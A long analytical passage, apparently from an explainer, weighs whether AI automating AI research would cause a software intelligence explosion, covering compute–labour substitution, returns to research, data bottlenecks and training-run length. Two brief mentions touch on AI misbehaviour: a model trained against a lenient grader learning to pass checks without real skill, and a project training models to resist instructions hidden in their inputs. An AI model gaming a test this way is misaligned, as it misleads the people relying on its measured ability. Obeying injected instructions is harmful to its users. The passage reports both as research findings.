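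Whitfill and Wu first measured compute in arithmetic operations and estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. A company with 300 units of research compute and a 100-unit training run can run three of these frontier experiments. If smaller experiments teach it as much, it can run more, but the estimate doesn't change as long as the experiments need a constant fraction of the compute used in the training run. With this second measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour does not help without more frontier experiments.

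The same data can support both results. In an invented example, wages stay the same over several years, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company comes to use 100 times as much research compute per employee. Labour has become ten times as expensive relative to compute, so the 100-fold rise in compute per employee implies that σ is 2.

But the company's training runs have also grown 100-fold. A frontier experiment now needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs ten times as much. Despite the higher cost, the company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee. It has not replaced any of them with labour, so σ is 0.

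Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is correct, though they have better data for the first. But taking account of the size of training runs changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if only the amount of compute mattered.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Companies do not normally publish these figures, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. The second estimate therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

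The ratio looks far too low. They applied it to the training compute of released models, but Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. The error matters only if its size changed over time, because an error of the same size in every year would affect only the constant in the equation. Nobody knows whether the ratio was similar in 2016, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory.

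The other data have problems too. The employee numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind. Compute also became cheaper in the same years that companies came to believe in larger models and raised the money to train them. They may have bought more compute for those reasons rather than because it had become cheaper relative to labour.

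The first estimate falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used. It falls to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently, and that value would make labour and compute weak complements. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### What the growth of compute since 2012 implies

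Another test is to compare how much compute and labour have grown since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the present boom in deep learning. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by very roughly eight orders of magnitude. The labour devoted to leading AI systems has grown by perhaps three or four, and by less after allowing for duplicated work.

Compute has grown by eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and labour by three and a half. If the two were poor substitutes, such uneven growth should have made one of them almost worthless at some point. Suppose p is −0.4 and both inputs are equally useful today. Compute would then have been by far the scarcer input in 2012, and doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only 1 per cent. The figure is 8 per cent if p is −0.2, and 19 per cent if p is −0.1. It is hard to believe that twice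 as many good researchers would have made a difference of only 1 per cent, so this argument favours values of p close to zero.

Companies' spending also suggests that labour can substitute for compute. If the two were poor substitutes, compute's share of company budgets should have fallen as chips became cheaper, but companies now spend more on compute than on researchers.

The argument is much weaker if the scarce input is frontier experiments. Training runs have grown about as fast as the compute for experiments, or faster, so the number of frontier experiments a company can run has probably not changed by orders of magnitude. If effective labour has grown tenfold over the same period, and the two inputs were equally useful at the start, a p of −0.4 gives an elasticity of about 0.7 for experiments and 0.3 for labour today. Experiments would be the more valuable input, but more researchers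 would still help. This closely resembles real AI companies, where researchers ask for more compute and companies pay very high salaries to get more researchers. A company that enlarges its training runs has to buy more compute to keep the number of frontier experiments constant, which would explain its spending on compute.

A thought experiment also counts against a low limit on how much extra research labour can speed up progress. A company with the same chips as OpenAI, but whose staff thought ten times more slowly and included nobody better than OpenAI's median researcher, would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. It would then be strange if staff ten times faster than OpenAI's brought hardly any gain, since the benefits of better researchers would have to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

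As with Loosemore and Goertzel's argument about scientists and experiments, this would be less of a coincidence than it seems, because companies buy chips to suit the staff they have. The gains from adding only labour could therefore start to shrink as soon as labour grows relative to compute from its present level. But the slow company could also benefit from spare chips by running automated searches that need little thought, and to that extent the two inputs are substitutes.

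### More experiments on the same chips

Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion hold research compute constant. Davidson objects that researchers need experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment requires. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train a model of the same capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, past improvements in algorithms made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

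This changes the mathematics completely. Better software now multiplies both inputs, and multiplying both inputs by A also multiplies research effort by A:

F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L).

Efficiency then improves in proportion to A^(φ + λ). Growth is explosive if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the elasticity of substitution. With the invented values in the table, the sum is 1.2, so growth would be explosive even if labour and experiments could not replace each other at all.

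The objection holds only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of the same capability. AI companies have mostly used efficiency gains to train more capable models, not to train the same models more cheaply. If efficiency doubles, each research chip does twice as much useful work, but so does each chip in the next large training run. Whitfill and Wu point out that these two gains cancel, so the company can run the same number of frontier experiments as before.

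Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn enough from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of a company's compute. He also argues that if algorithmic progress required frontier-sized experiments, it would already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so at recent rates the number of frontier-sized runs the stock can support falls by about a quarter every year. Yet algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed over the past decade.

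This is good evidence against the strictest version of the sceptics' claim, in which progress is proportional to the number of frontier experiments, but weaker evidence against milder versions. The number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which could have hidden a slowdown. A leading company's supply of experiments may also have fallen much less than the world's, since OpenAI's computing power grew almost as fast as the size of training runs. Ho and Whitfill also consider the evidence that software has improved at a constant rate quite weak.

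A company could also stop making its models more capable for a while. If it has 300 units of research compute and its best model takes 100 units to train, it can run three frontier experiments. Once training is ten times as efficient, the same model takes only ten units, and the company can run 30. It could use these experiments to make its AI researchers need less compute, so that it could run more of them, and return to larger models later. This would work if the methods it found carried over to more capable models, but it would work less well for methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

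The compute needed for an experiment may also fall more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher. A trick that halves the compute needed to run a finished model lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, but does not reduce the compute needed to train a new model. If labour and experiments are complements, whichever grows more slowly eventually limits progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain in efficiency appears only in large runs, which suggests that the compute needed for small experiments, in particular, has fallen fairly slowly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cautiously assumes in its model that better software increases cognitive labour in proportion, while compute for experiments stays constant.

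### Measuring substitution directly

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and propose experiments on the research process. One is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and count the improvements each group finds. Another is to check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to run these experiments at the frontier.

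Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies vary both the labour and the compute they give to different teams. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

Managers could probably say whether they need labour or compute more. But their answers could hardly settle whether there is a low ceiling on how far labour can make up for scarce compute. Doubling labour has almost the same effect with a low ceiling as with none, so a useful test would have to change labour by a much larger factor. No employer could do this with people, but a company could give two teams the same compute for experiments and give one team a thousand times as many AI agents as the other.

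## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than AI can find them?

A company's progress could slow even with any number of AI researchers and enough chips for all their experiments, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. Buying more of any one input would not fix this. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but it also gives the company more or better AI researchers. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

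### Jones's model of innovation

Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of technology (here, algorithmic efficiency), I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays fixed, A's growth rate will have halved by the time A has quadrupled. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up discovery. Doubling the growth rate takes twice the effort if λ is 1, but four times the effort if λ is 0.5, because researchers get in each other's way. Whitfill and Wu's equation has the same form, with φ equal to 1 − β.

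If β is above zero, constant research effort makes technology grow more and more slowly. For technology (A) to grow at a steady rate, research effort (I) must grow too, with I^λ growing as fast as A^β. A then grows λ/β times as fast as I. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r = 2, technology doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

### Moore's law and the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. Effort had risen substantially, while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors has fallen by about 6.8 per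 cent a year, according to The Register's article on an early version of the paper, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

The same figures imply a high r, which favours an intelligence explosion. Better chips got much harder to invent, but fairly slow growth in research effort made up for it. If chip density kept doubling every two years while productivity per researcher fell by 6.8 per cent a year, the number of researchers must have grown by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every ten years. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling in the number of researchers, so r was about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though these may be somewhat too high.

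For the US economy as a whole, r looks far lower. Productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues distrust that figure because the data do not even rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The two series rose together so steadily that the 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three would for distinguishing β from λ.

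### The threshold at r = 1

Once AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up.

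For the general case, suppose that research effort is proportional to algorithmic efficiency and that doubling effort doubles the rate of discovery (λ = 1). Efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers to do the work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

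times as long as the last. At r = 1, this factor is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. At r = 1.2, it is 0.89, so each doubling is shorter than the last. Even an endless series of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first, since 1/(1 − 0.89) is about 9. At r = 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and progress slows down.

If the first doubling takes a month, larger gains take this long:

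| r | Each doubling takes | 32-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | Million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 31 months | 85 years | 87,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 10 months | 4.5 years | 91 years |
| 1 | as long | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 months | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

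Whether r is above 1 matters far more for a million-fold gain than for a 32-fold one. Forethought points out that even with an r of 0.7, AI could improve for about a year at roughly today's pace, which includes the gains from more and better chips. AI systems would already be good enough to do all the research by then, so a company or government could not treat an r below 1 as a guarantee of safety. An r above 1 would not lead to infinite efficiency either, because there must be some limit to what software can do on fixed hardware, and r would fall to zero as AI approached it.

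The calculation also assumes that labour is the only input to research. Suppose instead that compute (K) and labour (L) each supply half of research effort, in the Cobb–Douglas form K^0.5 × L^0.5. If compute is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but raises research effort only 1.41-fold. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. With an r of 1.2, progress now slows, and each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before. If labour supplies only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, r must exceed 3. The threshold returns to 1 if better software also proportionally reduces the compute that experiments need.

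The value of r needed for explosive growth can be even lower if AI pays for more hardware. In an example growth model from Erdil and colleagues, machines do the research and part of the economy's output buys more machines. Growth then explodes if r + α is above 1, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to machines. If α is 0.4, an r just above 0.6 is enough. This is no longer a software intelligence explosion, and it can go only as fast as factories can build the machines.

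### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues have their best data for the chess program Stockfish. They measured its efficiency by how much less computation newer versions need to play as well as older ones, and research effort by the number of test runs its developers completed each day. They also studied four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (where efficiency means learning from less experience), linear programming (finding the best plan under certain kinds of constraint) and SAT solvers (which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together). For these, they had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

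| Domain | Period | Measure of effort | r, with 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |

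Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. That estimate is also among the least reliable. Its rate of improvement is based on a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and on the assumption that hardware performance doubled every two years.

The chess estimate has the opposite problem. The data are good, but a test run is mostly compute, so the estimate reflects the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking. The chess data also show how inaccurate simpler methods can be. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full statistical model. The other domains have too little data to check whether the model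 fits them.

Forethought starts from these estimates and adds a very rough one for algorithms in general. Half of all families of algorithms improved by at least 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Forethought also argues that the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which multiply the gains from better training, and new capabilities, which do not show up as efficiency. It thinks each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

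That guess applies to a world in which compute keeps growing. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers it to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves r on either side of the threshold. (This range already allows for the shortage of compute, so comparing it with the higher threshold of 2 would count the shortage twice.)

The correction could well be larger. In an invented example, efficiency doubles every year, the number of researchers every two years and experimental compute every six months. Someone who counts only researchers finds that efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so r is 2, well above 1. But if compute supplies half of research effort, total effort doubles 1.25 times a year and r is 0.8. With chips fixed, r would also have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, so the conclusion changes from a clear explosion to a clear slowdown. Experimental compute has grown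 much faster than the number of researchers, so estimates of r for AI that measure research effort only by counting authors deserve considerable suspicion. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 calibration uses more recent evidence from AI companies.

### Thorstad's fishing pond

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that AI could improve itself until it was many times as intelligent as people. One of his reasons is that new ideas get harder to find as research goes on, just as fish get harder to catch in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easiest ones go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields grew 15 per cent more slowly.

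Thorstad argues that new ideas get harder to find whether humans or AI systems are looking for them. He allows one partial exception, because human researchers have to master an ever larger body of existing knowledge before they can add to it, and AI systems are very good at absorbing existing knowledge.

Thorstad also argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the number of AI researchers grows too. At r = 1.2, after ten doublings of efficiency, the next doubling takes about 320 times as much work as the first, but there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers, so it takes less than a third of the time. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad has to show that r is below the threshold, and the history of Moore's law shows that productivity can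 fall eighteenfold while r stays well above 1.

Thorstad is more convincing on whether rapid growth would last. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He compares Chalmers's reasoning with a 1960 model of world population, which extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

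Estimates of r have the same weakness, because they are based on a decade or two of progress by people. If r started at 1.4 and fell by 0.05 with every doubling of efficiency, it would reach 1 after eight doublings. AI software would then be 256 times as efficient. That could still transform the world, but it is far short of the 100,000-fold gain in Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion.

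### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the history of human research probably understates what AI could do. He asks how much an AI would gain from "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its intelligence to increase its intelligence. People have never been able to do much of this. They reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in better tools and more researchers, but their brains didn't get bigger or faster. An AI could use its discoveries to get more hardware, think faster and improve its own algorithms.

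Yudkowsky's example is the speed explosion from his 1996 essay, but with a first doubling of 18 months, so that computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe the exact figures, but he thinks they are a good reason to expect faster progress than before.

His calculation ignores the growing number of human engineers that Moore's law required, though he mentions elsewhere that Intel's research spending grew exponentially. Including this growth in engineers makes little difference. With r = 5, the first three doublings take 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months, and the series ends after 42 months instead of 36. He also omits the time that factories need to make the chips, which matters much more.

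In 2001, Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law should keep its old pace once machines were far more intelligent than people. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. That would require r to be exactly 1, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should be. Forethought suggests that growth could still stay close to exponential if people held AI progress back whenever it became alarmingly fast and relaxed when it slowed.

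Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this argument incredibly oversimplified, and it is weak evidence about AI research, because natural selection is a very different process and nobody has a good measure of how much each step improved brains.

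### Researchers that improve themselves

Thorstad is probably right that ideas will get harder for AI researchers to find, and Yudkowsky is right that human history cannot show what happens when the researchers themselves keep improving. But the human evidence may not always err in the same direction.

Measuring research effort by the number of researchers probably makes r look too low in some fields. When a field grows quickly, its new researchers may be less able than the existing ones, so real effort grows more slowly than the number of people. Yudkowsky suspects that this explains much of the apparent slowdown in science. A company that runs more copies of its best AI researcher does not have this problem, although identical copies may well have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

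Growing compute, on the other hand, makes r look higher than it is. Forethought points out that each new generation of hardware let researchers look for methods that work only at that scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. With a fixed stock of chips, this supply of easy methods would run out. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the supply was important, since most of the gain they found came from methods whose advantage grows with scale.

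There is also no good evidence about the value of greater intelligence. The estimates of r treat an improvement in AI as equivalent to adding researchers of the same quality. One much better researcher might find ideas that a thousand ordinary ones would miss. But Thorstad notes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers, so greater general intelligence need not make AI proportionally better at improving AI.

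Speed may matter as much as quality. A company can use more efficient software to run more AI researchers or to make each one think faster. For chess, Erdil and colleagues estimate β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39. With those values, if doubling efficiency only doubles the number of tests that run side by side, each doubling takes about 6 per cent longer than the last. If it instead makes the whole research process, both thinking and tests, run twice as fast, each doubling takes 30 per cent less time.

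The second case requires every research step to speed up, including those that involve no thinking. Yudkowsky gives a physics example of how much a small delayed part can matter. In the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the multiplication had been the same without the delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

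## Data, feedback from the world and elapsed time

The delayed neutrons in Chicago slowed the whole chain reaction because it could not keep growing without them. Data that people have to collect, trials that run at the speed of the physical world, training runs that last months, and chip factories that take years to build could slow AI research in the same way. But a slow input stops progress from accelerating only if every route to better AI needs it and better AI cannot reduce the amount each step needs.

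The second condition makes a large difference. In the chip example at the start, no doubling of computing speed could take less than six months, because the time needed to make and test the chips never shrank. If the first new generation of AI requires three months of waiting and each later one requires 20 per cent less than the last, the waiting for an endless series of generations totals only 15 months.

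Two economic models from 2026 reach different conclusions about growth because the results depend on how quickly bottlenecks shrink, and that speed may differ from one input to another. In one case that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers, AI becomes much more productive at the research tasks it has taken over, but growth slows because the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

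### Why code and mathematics are easy to check

A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, and it can check a formal proof line by line. The article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, in the AI news publication Transformer, explains how companies turn such checks into training data. An AI generates a large number of problems, and the company keeps only the examples that pass the checks.

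Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. After 100,000 attempts, the checker has picked out about 1,000 correct solutions, and training on them might raise the success rate to one in ten. The next 100,000 attempts then yield 10,000 solutions, without anyone having to write them. Without the checker, someone would have to find the first 1,000 among 99,000 wrong answers.

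Medicine has no such checker. Doctors have to give a new drug to patients and wait to see who recovers. A manager who reorganises a company may not know for years whether it helped, and can't rerun those years without the reorganisation. A robot has to move real objects at real speed, and its parts wear out. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical post from 2025, adds that real-world conditions keep changing, so an AI that controls physical systems needs constant retraining just to stay as good as it was.

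Slow tests limit research differently from expensive ones. With enough money and patients, a company could test 1,000 drugs side by side. But if a treatment needs ten rounds of trial and correction, each lasting a year, it will take ten years however many drugs the company tests at once. A better researcher might need only three rounds, or find an early sign in the blood that, after a month, predicts how the round will turn out. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models how much AI speeds up a field as depending on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of bottlenecks, which varies between fields.

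Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, gives another reason why code is special. Programs are text, so a collection of them contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) compares training on descriptions and advice to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games.

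Reed also argues that some feedback doesn't exist until somebody tries something out. Customers reveal what they want by buying or not buying, so a simulator inside a data centre can't get that information. He calls this point speculative, and it is probably too strong as a general claim, since companies already predict some demand from past sales. But they still have to find out whether those predictions were right.

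Even for code, automatic checks are less reliable than they look. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. An AI trained against such a check may learn to pass it without becoming a much better programmer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

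### The case for a data bottleneck

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three ways developers can be short of data. They may need more examples of the same kind, better examples of the same skills, or examples of skills that their data doesn't cover. For instance, a company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

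AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Meta's Llama 2 with the newer Qwen3. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks developers care about. It includes vast numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages.

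If Millidge is right, the efficiency estimates in earlier sections partly measure the work of collecting and writing data. AI systems that only invented better training methods would then speed up a smaller part of progress than those estimates suggest. Millidge bases his claim on experience and says he gives no detailed evidence. He proposes testing it directly by training models with old and new methods on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. He also sees signs that new methods have recently begun to contribute more.

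Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written examples and ratings, at about $1 billion each. Some people guess that around 20 per cent of compute goes to generating data, which would mean billions more spent on data.

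Money does not immediately produce more experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces or games in which an AI practises a task and receives a score. One project trains models to resist instructions hidden in the text they read. The company needs people who are very good at attacking models this way to design the tasks, and McIntyre told the publication Transformer that the number available to hire is limited. He warned that if developers try to go too fast, "you'll just produce slop".

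Reed also cites Mechanize, another supplier, which says each environment takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, 1,000 engineers would build about 50,000 environments a year. Doubling that output would require twice as many engineers, or an AI that could do their job.

AI research itself requires many skills with few written examples, such as choosing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Reed therefore expects a shortage of data to slow an intelligence explosion from the start. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to train on them would fail, and they would need more time to learn how to use such data. He thinks such delays would add several years.

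According to a post on Interconnects, researchers who work on data inside AI companies look through examples, build intuitions and sometimes get lucky. In the Tülu 3 project, a small set of artificial instructions unexpectedly also improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. The developers would not have found this by searching for a higher score, according to the post. In a comment below it, a reader who expects a rapid intelligence explosion replies that the forecast under discussion assumes AI systems will beat people at all AI research, including messy work with data. This answers the claim that messy work sets a permanent limit, but leaves open when AI will become good enough at it.

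Researchers mentioned data less often than compute in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 16 who raised possible constraints on the path to autonomous AI research, 11 mentioned compute and five mentioned data.

### Making data and needing less of it

Forethought accepts that a lack of data may significantly delay the automation of AI research, but expects it to matter less after that. Software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, so continued progress doesn't necessarily require more data. Researchers can also reuse data across experiments, which they can't do with compute.

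Better data is harder to get. Most past improvements brought the data closer to the quality human experts can provide, for instance by removing bad web pages or paying bankers to build financial models. Once AI systems are better than experts, they have to make the data themselves. They can do this by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual, then training a new model to reach the same answer quickly. They can also design problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought expects both methods to work, but to take more effort than hiring an expert.

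Today's models learned how to work with transformer networks from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI invents a replacement for transformers, no such material will exist for it, so the AI will have to write its own. Forethought notes that artificial data often works less well than mixtures that include some human-written data.

Forethought argues that these constraints would slow an explosion without stopping it, because they lengthen every doubling by about the same proportion. With the r of 1.2 from the previous section and a first doubling that takes a month, an endless series of doublings would take about nine months. If the lack of human data made every doubling take 50 per cent longer, the series would take about 14 months, but each doubling would still be shorter than the last.

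This depends heavily on the effort needed to produce data staying the same. If it grew by more than about 12 per cent with each doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. That could happen if each improvement in data quality took a disproportionate amount of extra thinking, which uses scarce compute. Forethought plausibly argues that the effort should stay the same because every new method equally lacks human explanations, but it gives no measurements. It also notes that data quality in many areas is already close to that of top human experts. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

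The evidence that artificial data works is good in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and much weaker elsewhere. Models clearly learn the tasks in their simulated environments, but Forethought says this learning still seems to transfer poorly to other tasks, and Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence of better transfer. If this continues, developers may have to build separate environments for most parts of AI research.

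Another solution is an algorithm that learns more from each example. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed, so fast learning is possible. Forethought is unsure how much more efficiently language models now use training examples, but it is more hopeful about learning within a task, where a model picks up new information from its instructions and recent experience without retraining. Models already need far fewer examples to learn this way.

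Reed replies that efficient learning does not help when there are no examples to learn from. He also doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning algorithm would work best in the outside world. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. It cites AlphaZero's method and the transformer, which was designed for text but also handles images and sound. Researchers could develop a learning algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test it on unfamiliar games, accounting software and a few real jobs. This seems a reasonable way to find a good algorithm, though the AI would still have to learn each new job after leaving the data centre.

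Forethought thinks that could go quickly too. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have more than 300 years of experience in each job. The larger obstacle may be permission, since many companies' success depends on knowledge that they don't want competitors to have. Forethought expects AI companies to offer these companies large sums or exclusive access to models, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That leaves little time for failed deals, lawsuits, employees who refuse to help, and jobs where a decision's consequences take more than a year to appear.

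Nearly all training requires data, but AI research is the field in which developers can most easily get by with less. They can watch their own systems at work, test changes immediately and have AI write new exercises. Forethought would be surprised if a lack of data more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. That seems plausible once AI can do all AI research, but a shortage could easily cause a longer delay before such systems arrive. For medicine, management and robotics, much of the useful data will come only from trials and real use. An AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it can run a hospital.

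### Training runs

Training a neural network consists of a long series of small corrections. A program measures the network's errors on a batch of examples, adjusts the network slightly, and repeats. Each correction starts from the result of the previous one, so the program must make them one at a time. More chips can process more examples per correction, but beyond a certain point larger batches hardly reduce the number of corrections needed. A run with a million corrections of eight seconds each takes about three months.

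Training a leading model takes roughly three months, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They consider it very unlikely that AI will go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, as some earlier writers thought it might. Their reasons include training time and the limited supply of compute.

Developers choose how long to train a model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The longest training run* that runs would probably stay shorter than 14 to 15 months, because a competitor who started later could use better chips and methods and end up with a better model.

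Faster progress in chips and training methods gives AI developers a reason to shorten their training runs. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change the chips or methods once training has begun. If each year of delay in starting multiplies the amount of useful training per day by G, the best length for the run is 12/ln G months, where ln is the natural logarithm. For G = 2.3, that is about 14 months. If progress became ten times as fast, it would fall to 1.4 months.

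Companies can shorten training runs by giving up some of the gain from better methods. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that efficiency would have to double very roughly five times before the pace of software progress doubled, which corresponds to an r of 1.25. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so progress accelerates only slightly more slowly.

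The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes months. Forethought also built a simple model of this case, in which efficiency initially doubles about once a month. Half of the compute goes to finding better methods and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinite efficiency, which is impossible in reality but makes the versions easy to compare.

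| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
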